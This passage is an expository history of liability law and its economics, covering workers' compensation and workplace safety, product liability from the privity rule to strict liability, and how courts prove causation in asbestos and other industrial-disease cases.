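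Workers paid for much of this compensation themselves through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years, controlling for product prices and other influences. For each extra dollar of expected benefits, coal miners' earnings fell by about $1.72, roughly what it cost the employer to insure that dollar. Lumber workers' earnings fell by between 69 cents and $1.04. Wages in the unionised building trades did not fall. Non-union miners generally lost more than union miners, although this difference depends on the statistical method.

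Workers could still be better off, because the payment came when they most needed it. In a survey of 7,475 working-class households taken between 1917 and 1919, families in states with higher accident benefits saved less, other things being equal. Where expected benefits were $11 higher, about the difference between Virginia and Maryland, families saved $13 to $18 less a year, or roughly a fifth of average saving. This suggests that families had been saving against accidents because they could not buy enough insurance. Southern states, where the old system lasted longest, may have had lower savings for other reasons, but the result also held among states that had already changed their laws.

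### Did workplaces become safer?

Higher benefits give employers more reason to prevent accidents, but they also reduce what a worker loses by being careless, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. If workers knew every risk and could bargain over it at no cost, higher benefits might not change safety. Chelius explains in *The Control of Industrial Accidents* that employers would then pay for danger through either higher wages or compensation, depending on the rule, and would spend the same on prevention. But he found no wage premium for risk in data from 1967, which suggests that real bargaining does not work this well.

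Chelius's 1976 study, which Fishback and Kantor summarise, used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 to examine deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 percent of which happened at work. Controlling for safety regulation, Chelius found that both employer liability laws and workers' compensation reduced the death rate. Buffum reanalysed the same data in 1992 with more controls. Under some specifications the effect was smaller, and he could not rule out that it was zero.

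In coal mining, by contrast, death rates were higher under the new laws. Fishback's 1987 study covered 23 coal-producing states from 1903 to 1930 and controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, days worked and strikes. Employer liability laws were associated with a 20 percent higher death rate and workers' compensation with a 28 percent higher one. A 20 percent increase meant one more death for every 965 men working an average year. Buffum found similar increases of 25 and 19 percent.

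Fishback and Kantor explain the difference by who could prevent accidents, and at what cost. Miners were paid for each ton of coal they loaded, so they were tempted to fill one more car before propping up the roof. A miner hurt this way could expect little or nothing under the old rules, but could expect a payment under workers' compensation. A foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty miners in their separate workplaces, so paying the extra claims cost the company less than supervising more closely. In a factory, a foreman could see sixty workers in two hours, and the firm could put guards on blades and gears. Railways could also improve their equipment, and Buffum found that their accident rates fell after the federal act of 1906.

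This explanation fits the evidence, but Fishback and Kantor proposed it after seeing the results. Better reporting could also explain part of the rise in mining deaths, though it affects counts of lesser injuries much more. The appendixes to their book (Fishback and Kantor 2000) show that reports of serious non-fatal accidents rose two- to tenfold after the laws changed, while reports of deaths did not jump in the same way. Comparing injury counts before and after the laws is therefore a poor way to measure changes in safety.

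Later studies also reach conflicting results. Chelius's 1967 data, from 2,627 firms in 13 states, showed more injuries where benefits were higher. Viscusi and Moore's *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989) combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths by occupation, and estimated that fatality rates would be over 20 percent higher without workers' compensation. Their 1990 book also found that it reduced deaths. Both results could be right. Higher benefits could lead to more injuries but fewer deaths, because workers are unlikely to risk death for a benefit, and employers have more to gain from preventing expensive accidents. But every state had a compensation law by 1982, so Viscusi and Moore had to infer the effect of having no compensation from differences in benefits.

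The most recent of these studies, Huetvaughn and Benzarti's *Modern US Workers Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, tracked injuries before and after nine kinds of state reform, some more generous to workers and some less. It found no effect on injuries, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate responses in most cases. However, these reforms adjusted an existing system, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of introducing one.

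### Premiums and a firm's own record

Insurance can remove the employer's reason to prevent accidents. If every firm pays the same premium, a firm that spends money on safety shares the savings with its competitors. Insurers can avoid this through *experience rating*, which raises or lowers a firm's premium according to its own accident record.

The German associations sorted workplaces into risk classes and mostly charged each firm according to its wages and the past accidents of its whole class. In Guinnane and Streb's model, a firm in a class of n similar firms keeps only 1/n of what it saves by preventing accidents. If one of 50 firms prevents injuries that would have cost 1,000 marks, its own contributions fall by about 20 marks. The classes were also crude. In 1897 one association in the Rhineland gave gun-drilling firms and non-iron smelters the same risk figure of 35, although its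 own records gave 56 for the gun-drilling firms and 25 for the smelters.

Accidents per thousand German workers more than doubled between the mid-1880s and 1914, to 9.7. The rise came from minor accidents, which workers may have reported more often, so it makes the system look worse than it was. Deaths fell slowly, and serious non-fatal injuries fell by about half from the mid-1890s. The government regulator pressed the associations to use narrower classes, and the Rhineland association went from 7 classes to 33 in 1910. The associations also spent more on safety rules and inspectors. Guinnane and Streb's statistical analysis suggests that using these tools earlier and more consistently would have prevented more accidents.

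American insurers set a basic rate for each industry and then adjusted it for individual firms, though not very accurately. This was partly because a firm with twenty workers can go years without a serious accident whether or not it is careful, so its record is a poor guide to its risk. Firms can also cheat by listing workers under safer job titles to reduce their premiums. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) used federal accident investigations to study deaths during tasks outside a worker's official duties. When new laws raised insurance costs, employers paid workers more for taking such risks, which suggests that many firms were misclassifying workers in this way.

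Experience rating alone is not enough to reduce deaths. Insurers and state funds charged safer coal mines less, and mining companies responded with first-aid teams and safety training. Deaths still rose, because the companies could not cheaply prevent roof falls.

### Slow diseases

Under workers' compensation, injured workers no longer had to prove that their employer was at fault, but they still had to show that the job caused the harm. American laws covered accidents "arising out of" employment and "in the course of" it. The connection to work was usually easy to show for a crushed hand, but not for a disease that appeared years later. Time's *Industrial Safety* reported that people who had worked in the lamp industry in the 1940s were still dying decades later from berylliosis, a lung disease caused by beryllium dust. Lung cancer from asbestos could take more than twenty years to develop.

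Britain's 1906 act dealt with part of this problem by listing six diseases, including anthrax and lead poisoning, that employers had to treat like accidents. A list works well for diseases that are rare outside certain trades but badly for common cancers, where each patient faces the same problem of proof as the townspeople in the first section's factory example.

Adding a disease to the list can also take a long time. Mining companies in Canada once made workers breathe aluminium dust, which was supposed to protect them from silicosis, a lung disease caused by rock dust. Hazards, a British workplace safety magazine, reports that hundreds of these miners may have died of Parkinson's disease as a result. Canada recognised the illness as occupational only after a long campaign by Janice Martell, whose father, Jim Hobbs, was one of the miners. Workers who could neither get compensation nor sue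 their employer could sometimes sue the manufacturer of the material that had made them ill.

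## Mass-produced goods and the manufacturer's duty to strangers

In the nineteenth century, a worker or shopper who sued the maker of a dangerous product usually lost before the court considered how careful the maker had been. Courts required *privity*, a direct contractual relationship between the two parties, so only the product's buyer could sue over a defect, and only against the person who had sold it to them.

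### The mail coach

The Court of Exchequer gave the rule its classic form in *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply a mail coach and keep it in repair. Another firm had contracted to provide the horses and drivers, and it hired Winterbottom to drive. In August 1840 the coach broke down on the road to Holyhead because of hidden defects and threw him from his seat, leaving him lame for life.

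Lord Abinger held that Wright owed a duty only to the Postmaster-General, so the judges never decided whether Wright had neglected the repairs. Abinger reasoned that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and anyone walking along the road. Baron Alderson added that if courts went one step beyond the parties to the contract, they would have no reason not to go fifty. Winterbottom could not sue the Postmaster-General, and *Priestley v Fowler*, which Abinger had decided five years earlier, protected Winterbottom's employer. Abinger accepted that Winterbottom might be "remediless altogether".

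The rule mattered less when people bought their tools and furniture from the craftsman who made them. By the early twentieth century, as Gifford describes, factories sold to distributors, who sold to shops, and makers and users rarely met. A shopkeeper could not test what was inside a sealed tin, so he was seldom at fault for a defect, while the factory that could have prevented it had no contract with the customer. The buyer might have a claim against the shop under an *implied warranty*, the promise, which the law reads into a sale, that goods are fit for ordinary use. But the buyer's children, guests and employees usually had no contract with anyone in the chain.

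### MacPherson's wheel

American courts made exceptions for especially dangerous goods. In 1852 New York's highest court held a seller liable for putting a false label on a poison, although the victim had bought it from a druggist. Later cases extended the exception to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. But when the neighbour in *Losee v. Buchanan* also sued the maker of the steam boiler that had landed on the property, the court refused to extend the exception, because the mill had accepted and tested the boiler.

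The same court turned these exceptions into a general rule in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson was riding in a Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and not inspected it, though a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. Buick had sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson.

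Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care when its product will probably endanger people if carelessly made, and when it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. He pointed out that Buick admitted owing a duty only to the dealer, who was almost the only person certain not to use the car. Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had found a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer that a friend had bought for her.

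MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, who dissented, noted that the supplier had sold Buick 80,000 wheels and none had proved defective before this one. A jury could reasonably have decided that this record made inspection unnecessary. Some scholars have treated the decision as an early form of strict liability, but Goldberg and Zipursky reject that reading in *The Myths of MacPherson*.

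### Traynor's argument

Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand to the nerves and muscles. According to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages. She sued the bottling company, and a jury awarded her $2,900.

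The plaintiff in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) could not say what the company had done wrong, and a colleague had thrown away the broken glass. Her lawyers relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that seldom happens without it. The doctrine normally requires the defendant to have had control of the object. The Supreme Court of California decided that control during bottling was enough, provided nobody had damaged the bottle afterwards. The company showed that it checked the gas pressure and looked for flaws in the glass, but the court still allowed the jury to find it negligent.

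Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the company should be liable even if it had not been negligent. He reasoned that an injury could be an "overwhelming misfortune" to one person, whereas the manufacturer could insure against it and spread the cost among its customers through the price. The manufacturer could also do more to prevent injuries, because it could anticipate some dangers and stop others from recurring.

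Traynor argued that customers like Escola cannot answer a manufacturer's evidence of careful inspection, because they know little about how factories work and manufacturers often keep their processes secret. He thought that courts which let juries disregard such evidence were already imposing something close to strict liability, and that they should do so openly. He also considered the existing warranty process wasteful, since the customer sued the shop and the shop then had to recover the money from its supplier.

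Traynor limited the manufacturer's liability to injuries that occurred in normal and proper use and that the victim could trace to the product's condition when it reached the market.

### From warranty to strict liability

Courts first moved towards Traynor's position through contract law, starting with food. They held that a manufacturer's warranty covered the person who ate the food, and justified this with legal fictions, such as the idea that the warranty travelled with the goods. Manufacturers could still try to avoid a warranty by disclaiming it in the sales contract.

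In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc.* (1960), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered such a disclaimer. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth as a gift for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she heard something crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. The crash destroyed the evidence of what had broken, so the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim.

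The fine print on the back of the order form limited Chrysler's obligation to replacing defective parts within 90 days or 4,000 miles, if the owner paid to ship them to the factory. This was the standard warranty of the Automobile Manufacturers Association, so buyers had little chance of getting better terms from another maker. The court held that Chrysler had given the final buyer an implied warranty even though it had sold the car only to the dealer. According to Odgers in *Sales*, the court also refused on public policy grounds to enforce the disclaimer, and extended the warranty to the buyer's family and others using the car with his consent.

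The Supreme Court of California abandoned the contractual reasoning in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on a combination power tool, a present from his wife, when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. His experts testified that the screws holding the machine together were inadequate. The manufacturer objected that he had waited more than ten months to give it the notice that sales law required. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, replied that an injured consumer would hardly think of notifying a company he had never dealt with. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs outside contract, if it sells a product for use without inspection and a defect injures someone. Under this rule, a missing contract, a late notice or a disclaimer no longer defeated the claim.

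The American Law Institute adopted the principle in section 402A of its second Restatement, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reproduces in *402 A. Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2016). A business that sells a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for physical harm to that person or their property, even if it took all possible care and even if the victim did not buy the product from it. The rule covers shops and wholesalers as well as manufacturers.

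Section 402A left open whether bystanders could sue. In a case extracted in the Hong Kong textbook, the court allowed them to, reasoning that bystanders as a group buy most of the same products and so already help pay for the insurance. A dissenting judge objected that an innocent seller should not have to pay just because insurance was available. Gifford reports that by the mid-1980s virtually every American state had adopted strict liability for defective products.

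### Thalidomide and the European directive

Thalidomide exposed the weakness of negligence law in Europe. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it during pregnancy. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children before the company withdrew it in 1961. British families had to prove that Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, should have discovered the danger through tests that few companies then carried out. In 1968 a group of them settled for 40 percent of the damages they could have won. West Germany made drug manufacturers strictly liable in 1976.

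The European Community's product liability directive of 1985 extended strict liability to most other goods. The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Someone who cannot identify the producer may be able to claim against the supplier instead, and an importer into the Community is liable as a producer. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the producer put the product on the market, which can exclude claims for diseases that develop slowly.

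The directive also lets a producer escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states could remove this defence, but most kept it. In many countries, a company that sold a drug like thalidomide could therefore still argue that nobody could have known about the defect.

### Three kinds of defect

After a similar argument about unknown dangers and costly precautions, American law now distinguishes three kinds of defect. Open Casebook gives the third Restatement's definitions. A *manufacturing defect* exists when an item departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. Escola's bottle is an example. A *design defect* exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, so the fault is in every unit. A *failure to warn* means the product lacked reasonable instructions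 or warnings about its risks.

Most early strict liability cases concerned manufacturing defects, which are easier to judge because a court can compare the item with others from the same production line. In design cases, courts at first asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test worked badly for complicated machines. In *Heaton v. Ford Motor Co.* (1967), a truck moving at speed hit a rock five or six inches across, and the Oregon court thought jurors lacked the experience to know how a truck's wheel should behave afterwards.

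From the mid-1970s, courts turned instead to a *risk-utility* test, which compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Gifford equates this test with Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence. Under that formula, a party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

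Suppose a company sells 100,000 power saws without blade guards, and 20 users suffer injuries costing $50,000 each. Guards would have prevented 16 of the injuries, or $800,000 of harm, which is $8 per saw. If a guard costs $6, the design is defective and the company must compensate the people a guard would have protected. If a guard costs $10, the design is not defective and none of the 20 receives anything. In a real case, any loss of usefulness, such as an inability to cut thick boards, would also count against the guard.

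Now suppose the company had to pay for every injury. It would still leave off the $10 guard, since $1,000,000 in damages is less than $1,000,000 for guards plus $200,000 for the four injuries they would not prevent. The saws would be no safer, but each buyer would pay about $10 more and the injured users would be compensated. The risk-utility test keeps the incentive Traynor wanted to prevent accidents when prevention is worth its cost, but it gives up his proposal to spread the cost of the remaining accidents.

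Warning cases followed the same pattern. In 1982 New Jersey's highest court held asbestos manufacturers liable for not warning of dangers they said nobody could have known about. Two years later, in a drug case, the court judged the manufacturer by the knowledge available when it sold the product. Most courts now require warnings only of risks that a reasonable manufacturer knew or should have known about.

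In 1998, the American Law Institute replaced section 402A with the product liability volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which required victims of a bad design to identify a reasonable alternative. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, reports that courts have not widely adopted this demanding requirement, though most use some form of risk-utility test. Because most product suits concern designs or warnings, Gifford calls the strict liability revolution largely false. Victims still kept the right to sue a distant manufacturer, which Winterbottom's generation had lacked.

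### Safety, innovation and the cost of lawsuits

Product liability could discourage companies from developing new products or encourage them to make safer ones. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, Viscusi and Moore found that higher liability costs were associated with more research and new products when those costs were low to moderate, but with less of both when they were very high. Industries also differ in other ways that could explain this pattern, so it is only suggestive.

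Vitek, a small company that made jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont. In a January 1993 letter, reprinted in Galasso and Luo (2022), DuPont told its customers that the costs of dealing with implant makers had become unpredictable and excessive. Implant makers needed DuPont's materials, but DuPont could do without their business. Galasso and Luo's paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared implants with other technologies before and after suppliers' risk rose. It found a large fall in innovation in implants but no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves.

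*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), a second paper by the same economists, examines leading medical device companies. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and other companies making the same type of device introduced fewer new products, though they did not patent less. According to the Cato Institute's summary, the products introduced after litigation had fewer and less severe reported adverse events. Patients may have gained safer devices but waited longer for new ones, and the two effects are hard to compare without knowing how much good the missing devices would have done.

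A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that product liability costs more than it is worth for many widely sold products, because their manufacturers already lose customers when accidents become known and regulators set safety standards. Many victims also have insurance, which compensates them far more cheaply than lawsuits do. Studies of private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines had not shown that liability reduced accidents. They thought the case for liability was stronger where customers and regulators put little pressure on manufacturers to make products safe.

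Goldberg and Zipursky answered in the same journal that Polinsky and Shavell had underrated the benefits of product liability. They argued that customers often do not learn which products are dangerous, and that regulators miss hazards that lawsuits later bring to light. Insurance may cover hospital bills but not lost wages or pain. They also objected to judging the law only by its effect on accident rates and insurance, because a lawsuit lets an injured person hold a company to account for wronging them. Polinsky and Shavell replied that scepticism was justified until someone showed that the benefits exceeded the legal costs.

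The lack of a measured effect on aircraft or cars is weak evidence that liability does nothing, because regulation, technology and driving habits changed at the same time. The medical device results suggest that lawsuits can improve safety even in a regulated industry, but they do not settle whether the improvement is worth the expense. Dean Ball goes much further than Polinsky and Shavell in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He calls the expansion of liability a failure that made vaccines, insurance and public services scarcer while giving large awards to a few victims and nothing to most. He offers many examples but does not measure how much liability contributed to the scarcity.

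### Why software escaped

Software is also a mass-produced good, but its makers have mostly avoided product liability. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball describes how they offer programs "as is" and disclaim responsibility in licences that users cannot negotiate. Chrysler's order form worked in much the same way.

Whether courts enforce a seller's limits on liability depends mainly on the kind of loss. American sales law makes it very hard for a seller of consumer goods to exclude compensation for bodily injury, but it generally allows a seller to exclude commercial losses. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company had bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in its estimating program. The Supreme Court of Washington enforced a licence term that limited the company's compensation to the price of the software.

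Even without a licence, the *economic-loss rule* would defeat most such claims. It bars tort suits for purely financial harm, such as lost profits, when a product has injured nobody and damaged no other property. Traynor, who had done the most to create strict product liability, applied this limit to it in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), where a trucker had lost money because his new truck bounced violently. He reasoned that a manufacturer should be liable for physical injuries its products cause, but not for how well they perform in a customer's business unless it has promised that performance. Most software failures cause users to lose time, data or money, so they fall outside strict liability.

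When software contributes to a physical injury, the defendant can argue that code is not a product. Sharkey traces this argument to cases about information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people became severely ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to choose which mushrooms to eat. The court refused to apply product liability to the publisher because the book's contents were ideas and expression. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them directly, like an instrument. The third Restatement instead compares mass-marketed software to goods and custom-made software to services.

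Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. A California state court rejected product liability because each user's experience of a platform differs and a product is supposed to be a fixed thing. A federal judge in the same state instead examined features such as endless feeds one at a time, and let claims proceed over several that were close enough to physical products. A 2024 European directive expressly counts software as a product, while American courts are still deciding the question in suits over chatbots.

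## Industrial disease, pollution and easier proof of cause

Strict product liability let a sick worker sue the maker of a harmful material without proving carelessness, but he still had to prove that the material had made him ill. Cause was not in doubt in Escola's case, where an exploding bottle cut her hand. But when a cancer appears thirty years after exposure, the evidence often consists of statistics about groups of people, and a court has to decide what they prove about one patient.

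### The arithmetic of statistical cause

Epidemiologists study how often diseases occur in different groups. The *relative risk*, or RR, is the rate of a disease among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among similar people without the exposure. For each case that would have occurred anyway, the exposed group has RR cases, of which RR − 1 are extra. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the probability that the exposure caused any one case is:

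probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, written for American judges, discuss this fraction as the *attributable risk*.

Suppose 300 people who breathed a factory's emissions have a lung disease, and each has lost $100,000. If the relative risk is 1.5, the factory caused 100 of the cases, and the other 200 people would have fallen ill anyway. The probability that the factory caused any one patient's disease is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. That is less than half, so nobody recovers damages, and the factory pays nothing for $10 million of harm. If the relative risk is 3, the factory caused 200 cases and the probability for each patient is two thirds, so all 300 recover damages and the factory pays $30 million for $20 million of harm. A firm therefore pays nothing if the relative risk is just below 2, but about twice the harm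 it caused if the relative risk is just above 2.

Under *proportional liability*, the rule that Shavell's 1983 model supports, all 300 patients receive $33,333 each if the RR is 1.5 and $66,667 each if it is 3, so in total the factory pays for the harm it caused and no more. The individual payments are less satisfactory, because at an RR of 1.5 the 100 people the factory made ill each receive a third of what they lost, and the 200 it did not harm receive the same amount. People with a 5 percent probability of causation would also have claims, many too small to justify the cost of proving them.

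The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to divide damages this way in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A 13-year-old boy injured his hip falling out of a tree, and the hospital took five days to diagnose the injury. There was a 75 percent chance that his permanent disability was already unavoidable when he reached the hospital. The trial judge awarded him damages for losing the 25 percent chance of avoiding it, but the House of Lords overturned that award.

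Dutch courts also traditionally awarded either full damages or nothing. Samii and Keirse add in *Taxonomy of Asbestos Litigation in the Netherlands* that the Dutch standard, "a reasonable degree of certainty", is harder to meet than the balance of probabilities. But in 2006 the Dutch Supreme Court approved a proportional award to a smoker with lung cancer. An expert had estimated a 55 percent probability that asbestos at work caused the cancer, so the employer had to pay 55 percent of the loss.

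Several courts have used a relative risk of 2 as a test of cause. In *Novartis Grimsby Ltd v Cookson* (2007), a dye worker who had also smoked won his claim for bladder cancer because chemicals at work had more than doubled the risk from smoking. In *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v. Havner* (1997), a suit over a drug for pregnant women, the Texas Supreme Court saw a rational basis for the same threshold but warned that judges must also look for bias in the studies.

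An RR slightly above 2 is weak evidence about a particular patient. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips called it a "tenuous basis" for finding what had caused a disease. The studies may be too small, or the patient may differ from the people in them. He discussed an American judge's example of a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one, where an unidentified taxi knocks someone down. Based on the numbers alone, there is a 75 percent chance that the taxi was blue, but the two firms' accident records would be much better evidence. The formula also assumes that the exposure only adds cases. If it also makes people ill sooner than they would have been, the formula undercounts the people harmed.

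Hoppenbrouwers (2014), in *Chemical liability in risk society*, compared British, American, Dutch and French law on harm from chemicals and concluded that no single formula or principle could settle these cases. Courts have instead made cause easier to prove for particular diseases and against particular kinds of defendant.

### McGhee and Fairchild

James McGhee worked in hot brick kilns for the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines. The Board provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in sweat and brick dust, and he developed dermatitis. The Board breached its duty by failing to provide showers, but not by exposing him to the dust at work. The doctors agreed that cycling home unwashed had added to his risk, but they could not say by how much, or whether he would have escaped the disease if he had washed.

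In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords let McGhee recover in full. He had to show only that the Board's breach of duty had materially increased his risk of the disease he developed. Insolvency was not a concern, because the only defendant was a state-owned company.

Lord Salmon, one of the judges, defended the result with an example. Suppose 52 percent of workers would develop dermatitis with showers and 90 percent without them. A worker could not show that the missing showers had probably caused his illness, even though they had greatly increased the risk. The formula gives the same answer, since 38 / 90 is about 42 percent. Lord Salmon thought the worker could prove causation if the figures were 48 and 60 percent, because a worker with showers would then probably have stayed healthy. But he overlooked that the claimant did fall ill. Of every 60 workers who fell ill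 without showers, 48 would have been ill anyway, so the probability of causation is only 20 percent.

The House of Lords refused to go further in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A premature baby went blind after doctors negligently gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions he had suffered could also have caused the blindness. McGhee's dermatitis, by contrast, could only have been caused by brick dust. Because the blindness had several different possible causes, the claimant had to meet the ordinary standard of proof, and the evidence did not meet it.

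Mesothelioma made the problem harder. It is an incurable cancer, usually of the lining of the lungs, and asbestos causes nearly every case. The disease typically begins thirty years or more after exposure, and someone who worked in several shipyards or on several building sites cannot show where he inhaled the fibres that caused it. In December 2001 the Court of Appeal rejected such claims against every employer because the workers could not prove that any particular employer had probably caused the disease.

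The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd* (2002). A claimant now had to show that an employer had wrongfully exposed the worker to asbestos, that the exposure had materially increased the risk of mesothelioma, and that the worker had developed the disease. Lord Bingham limited his opinion to workers whose employers had all broken their duty and whose disease could not realistically have come from anything but asbestos at work. The law firm CMS, in *Asbestos ruling may have wide implications*, estimated that about 500 claims were pending and several thousand more would follow.

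*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. Insurers had generally accepted joint and several liability for mesothelioma since a trial judgment in 1988, and had divided the cost among themselves. The insurers of solvent employers had been paying the shares of firms that could not pay.

### Who paid an insolvent employer's share

The House of Lords changed that in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). Barker had been exposed to asbestos by two employers, one of them insolvent and without a known insurer, and by his own careless work as a self-employed plasterer. The court extended the *Fairchild* rule to his case. The claimant still had to prove the same things against each employer, but could collect from each only its share of the total risk. Judges could estimate that share from the length and intensity of each exposure and the type of asbestos.

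Lord Hoffmann reasoned that joint and several liability is fair when each defendant caused the harm, because nobody should owe less just because someone else caused it too. In this case, each employer had only possibly caused it. He said that dividing damages according to the probability that each employer had caused the harm would "smooth the roughness of the justice", and compared this approach to American rulings that divided damages among drug manufacturers by market share.

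The victims bore the cost of this approach. In one of the three cases, a shipyard worker named Patterson had died of mesothelioma after working for four careless employers. Two of them, insolvent along with their insurers, accounted for 83.22 percent of his exposure period. If his claim was worth £100,000, his family could collect only £16,780 under *Barker*, about half from each solvent firm. In another case, the five employers before the court accounted for 42.5 percent of the exposure, and nobody could pay for the rest.

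Parliament reversed this part of *Barker* less than three months later. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, every employer liable for a worker's mesothelioma was jointly and severally responsible for the whole loss. Patterson's family could now collect £100,000 from either solvent firm. That firm could claim contribution from others in proportion to their exposure of the worker, but it bore the shares of those that could not pay. The act applied only to mesothelioma, took effect retrospectively and did not change what a claimant had to prove.

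Enid Costello's case tested how far the rule went when there was only one careless employer. She worked for 18 years in the offices of a steel drum factory and inhaled a little asbestos as she moved around the site, in addition to the traces found in ordinary air. The trial judge found that the factory had raised her lifetime risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, an 18 percent increase, and dismissed the claim because the risk had not doubled.

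In *Sienkiewicz*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously held the employer, Greif, liable. The claimant had to show only that the exposure was more than trivial. Greif had to pay for the entire loss, although by the formula the probability that its asbestos had caused the cancer was 4.39 / 28.39, or about 15 percent. Because there was no other careless employer, Greif did not risk having to cover an insolvent employer's share, but it also could not claim contribution from anyone for the asbestos in the air. Lord Phillips called the combined effect of *Fairchild* and the act "draconian", and said that Parliament had willed it.

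He also asked why judges who could divide liability by exposure could not use the same figures to decide who had probably caused the disease. Under that test, an employer responsible for more than half the exposure would pay everything and the others nothing. Patterson's two solvent employers, with about 8 percent each, would have paid nothing. Lord Phillips answered that the data were too poor. Most came from heavily exposed workers, and scientists no longer thought a single fibre caused the disease, so later exposures might have added to the effect of earlier ones. He left open a return to the ordinary test if medical knowledge improved.

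Lord Hoffmann had said in *Barker* that the exception would not help someone whose lung cancer could have come from either asbestos or smoking. The Court of Appeal applied it to lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), but only after epidemiological evidence had shown that asbestos was the probable cause. The remaining doubt was about which employer's asbestos was responsible. The 2006 act did not cover lung cancer, so under *Barker* the employers sued paid only in proportion to the exposure they had caused. That was 35.2 percent, or £61,600 of a £175,000 loss.

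### Borel and Rutherford

American asbestos victims mostly sued manufacturers, because workers' compensation generally barred suits against their employers. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas shipyards and refineries from 1936 to 1969 and developed mesothelioma and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. He testified that he had known the dust was unpleasant but thought it dissolved in his lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers for failing to warn him and died before the trial.

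In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld an award to Borel's widow. The jury had set the total loss at about $79,000. The judges accepted that nobody could tell which exposure had done the damage. But asbestosis gets worse with each exposure, and Borel had worked with every defendant's products many times, so the jury could find that each had caused some of his injury. The claimant therefore had to prove substantial contact with each company's product, but not how much harm each product had done.

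The manufacturers were strictly, jointly and severally liable, so those that could pay also covered the shares of those that could not. For asbestosis, by contrast, British courts usually make each employer pay only for the part of the illness it caused, because the severity of the disease depends on the dose.

*Borel* opened the way to a large number of suits that eventually bankrupted many manufacturers. Lord Hoffmann cited this experience as a warning in *Barker*. As companies failed, joint and several liability fell on solvent businesses that might have contributed very little to the exposure.

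*Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997) concerned Charles Rutherford, a sheet-metal worker at a navy shipyard who had smoked for decades and died of lung cancer. The trial judge had told the jury that once the family proved he had been exposed to Owens-Illinois insulation, the company had to prove that its product was not a cause. The Supreme Court of California rejected this instruction and kept the burden of proof on the family. They had to show, to a reasonable medical probability, that the company's product was a substantial factor in the total dose of asbestos he had inhaled, and therefore in his risk of cancer, but they did not have to identify which fibres had started the tumour.

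The verdict stood despite the faulty instruction. The jury had assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault. Under rules California voters adopted in 1986, a company in its position could have to pay all the medical costs and lost earnings, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. If another company at fault was insolvent, the solvent defendants had to cover its share of the financial losses, but the victim could not recover its share of the damages for pain and suffering.

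The California rule resembles *Fairchild*, which came five years later, but is broader in one respect. The California judges said they were applying the ordinary law of causation to asbestos cancers, whereas the House of Lords called its rule an exception. A smoker with lung cancer could use the California rule without meeting the special conditions of the British exception, but he still had to persuade the jury that asbestos had contributed to his cancer.

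### Epidemiology and joint wrongdoing in Yokkaichi

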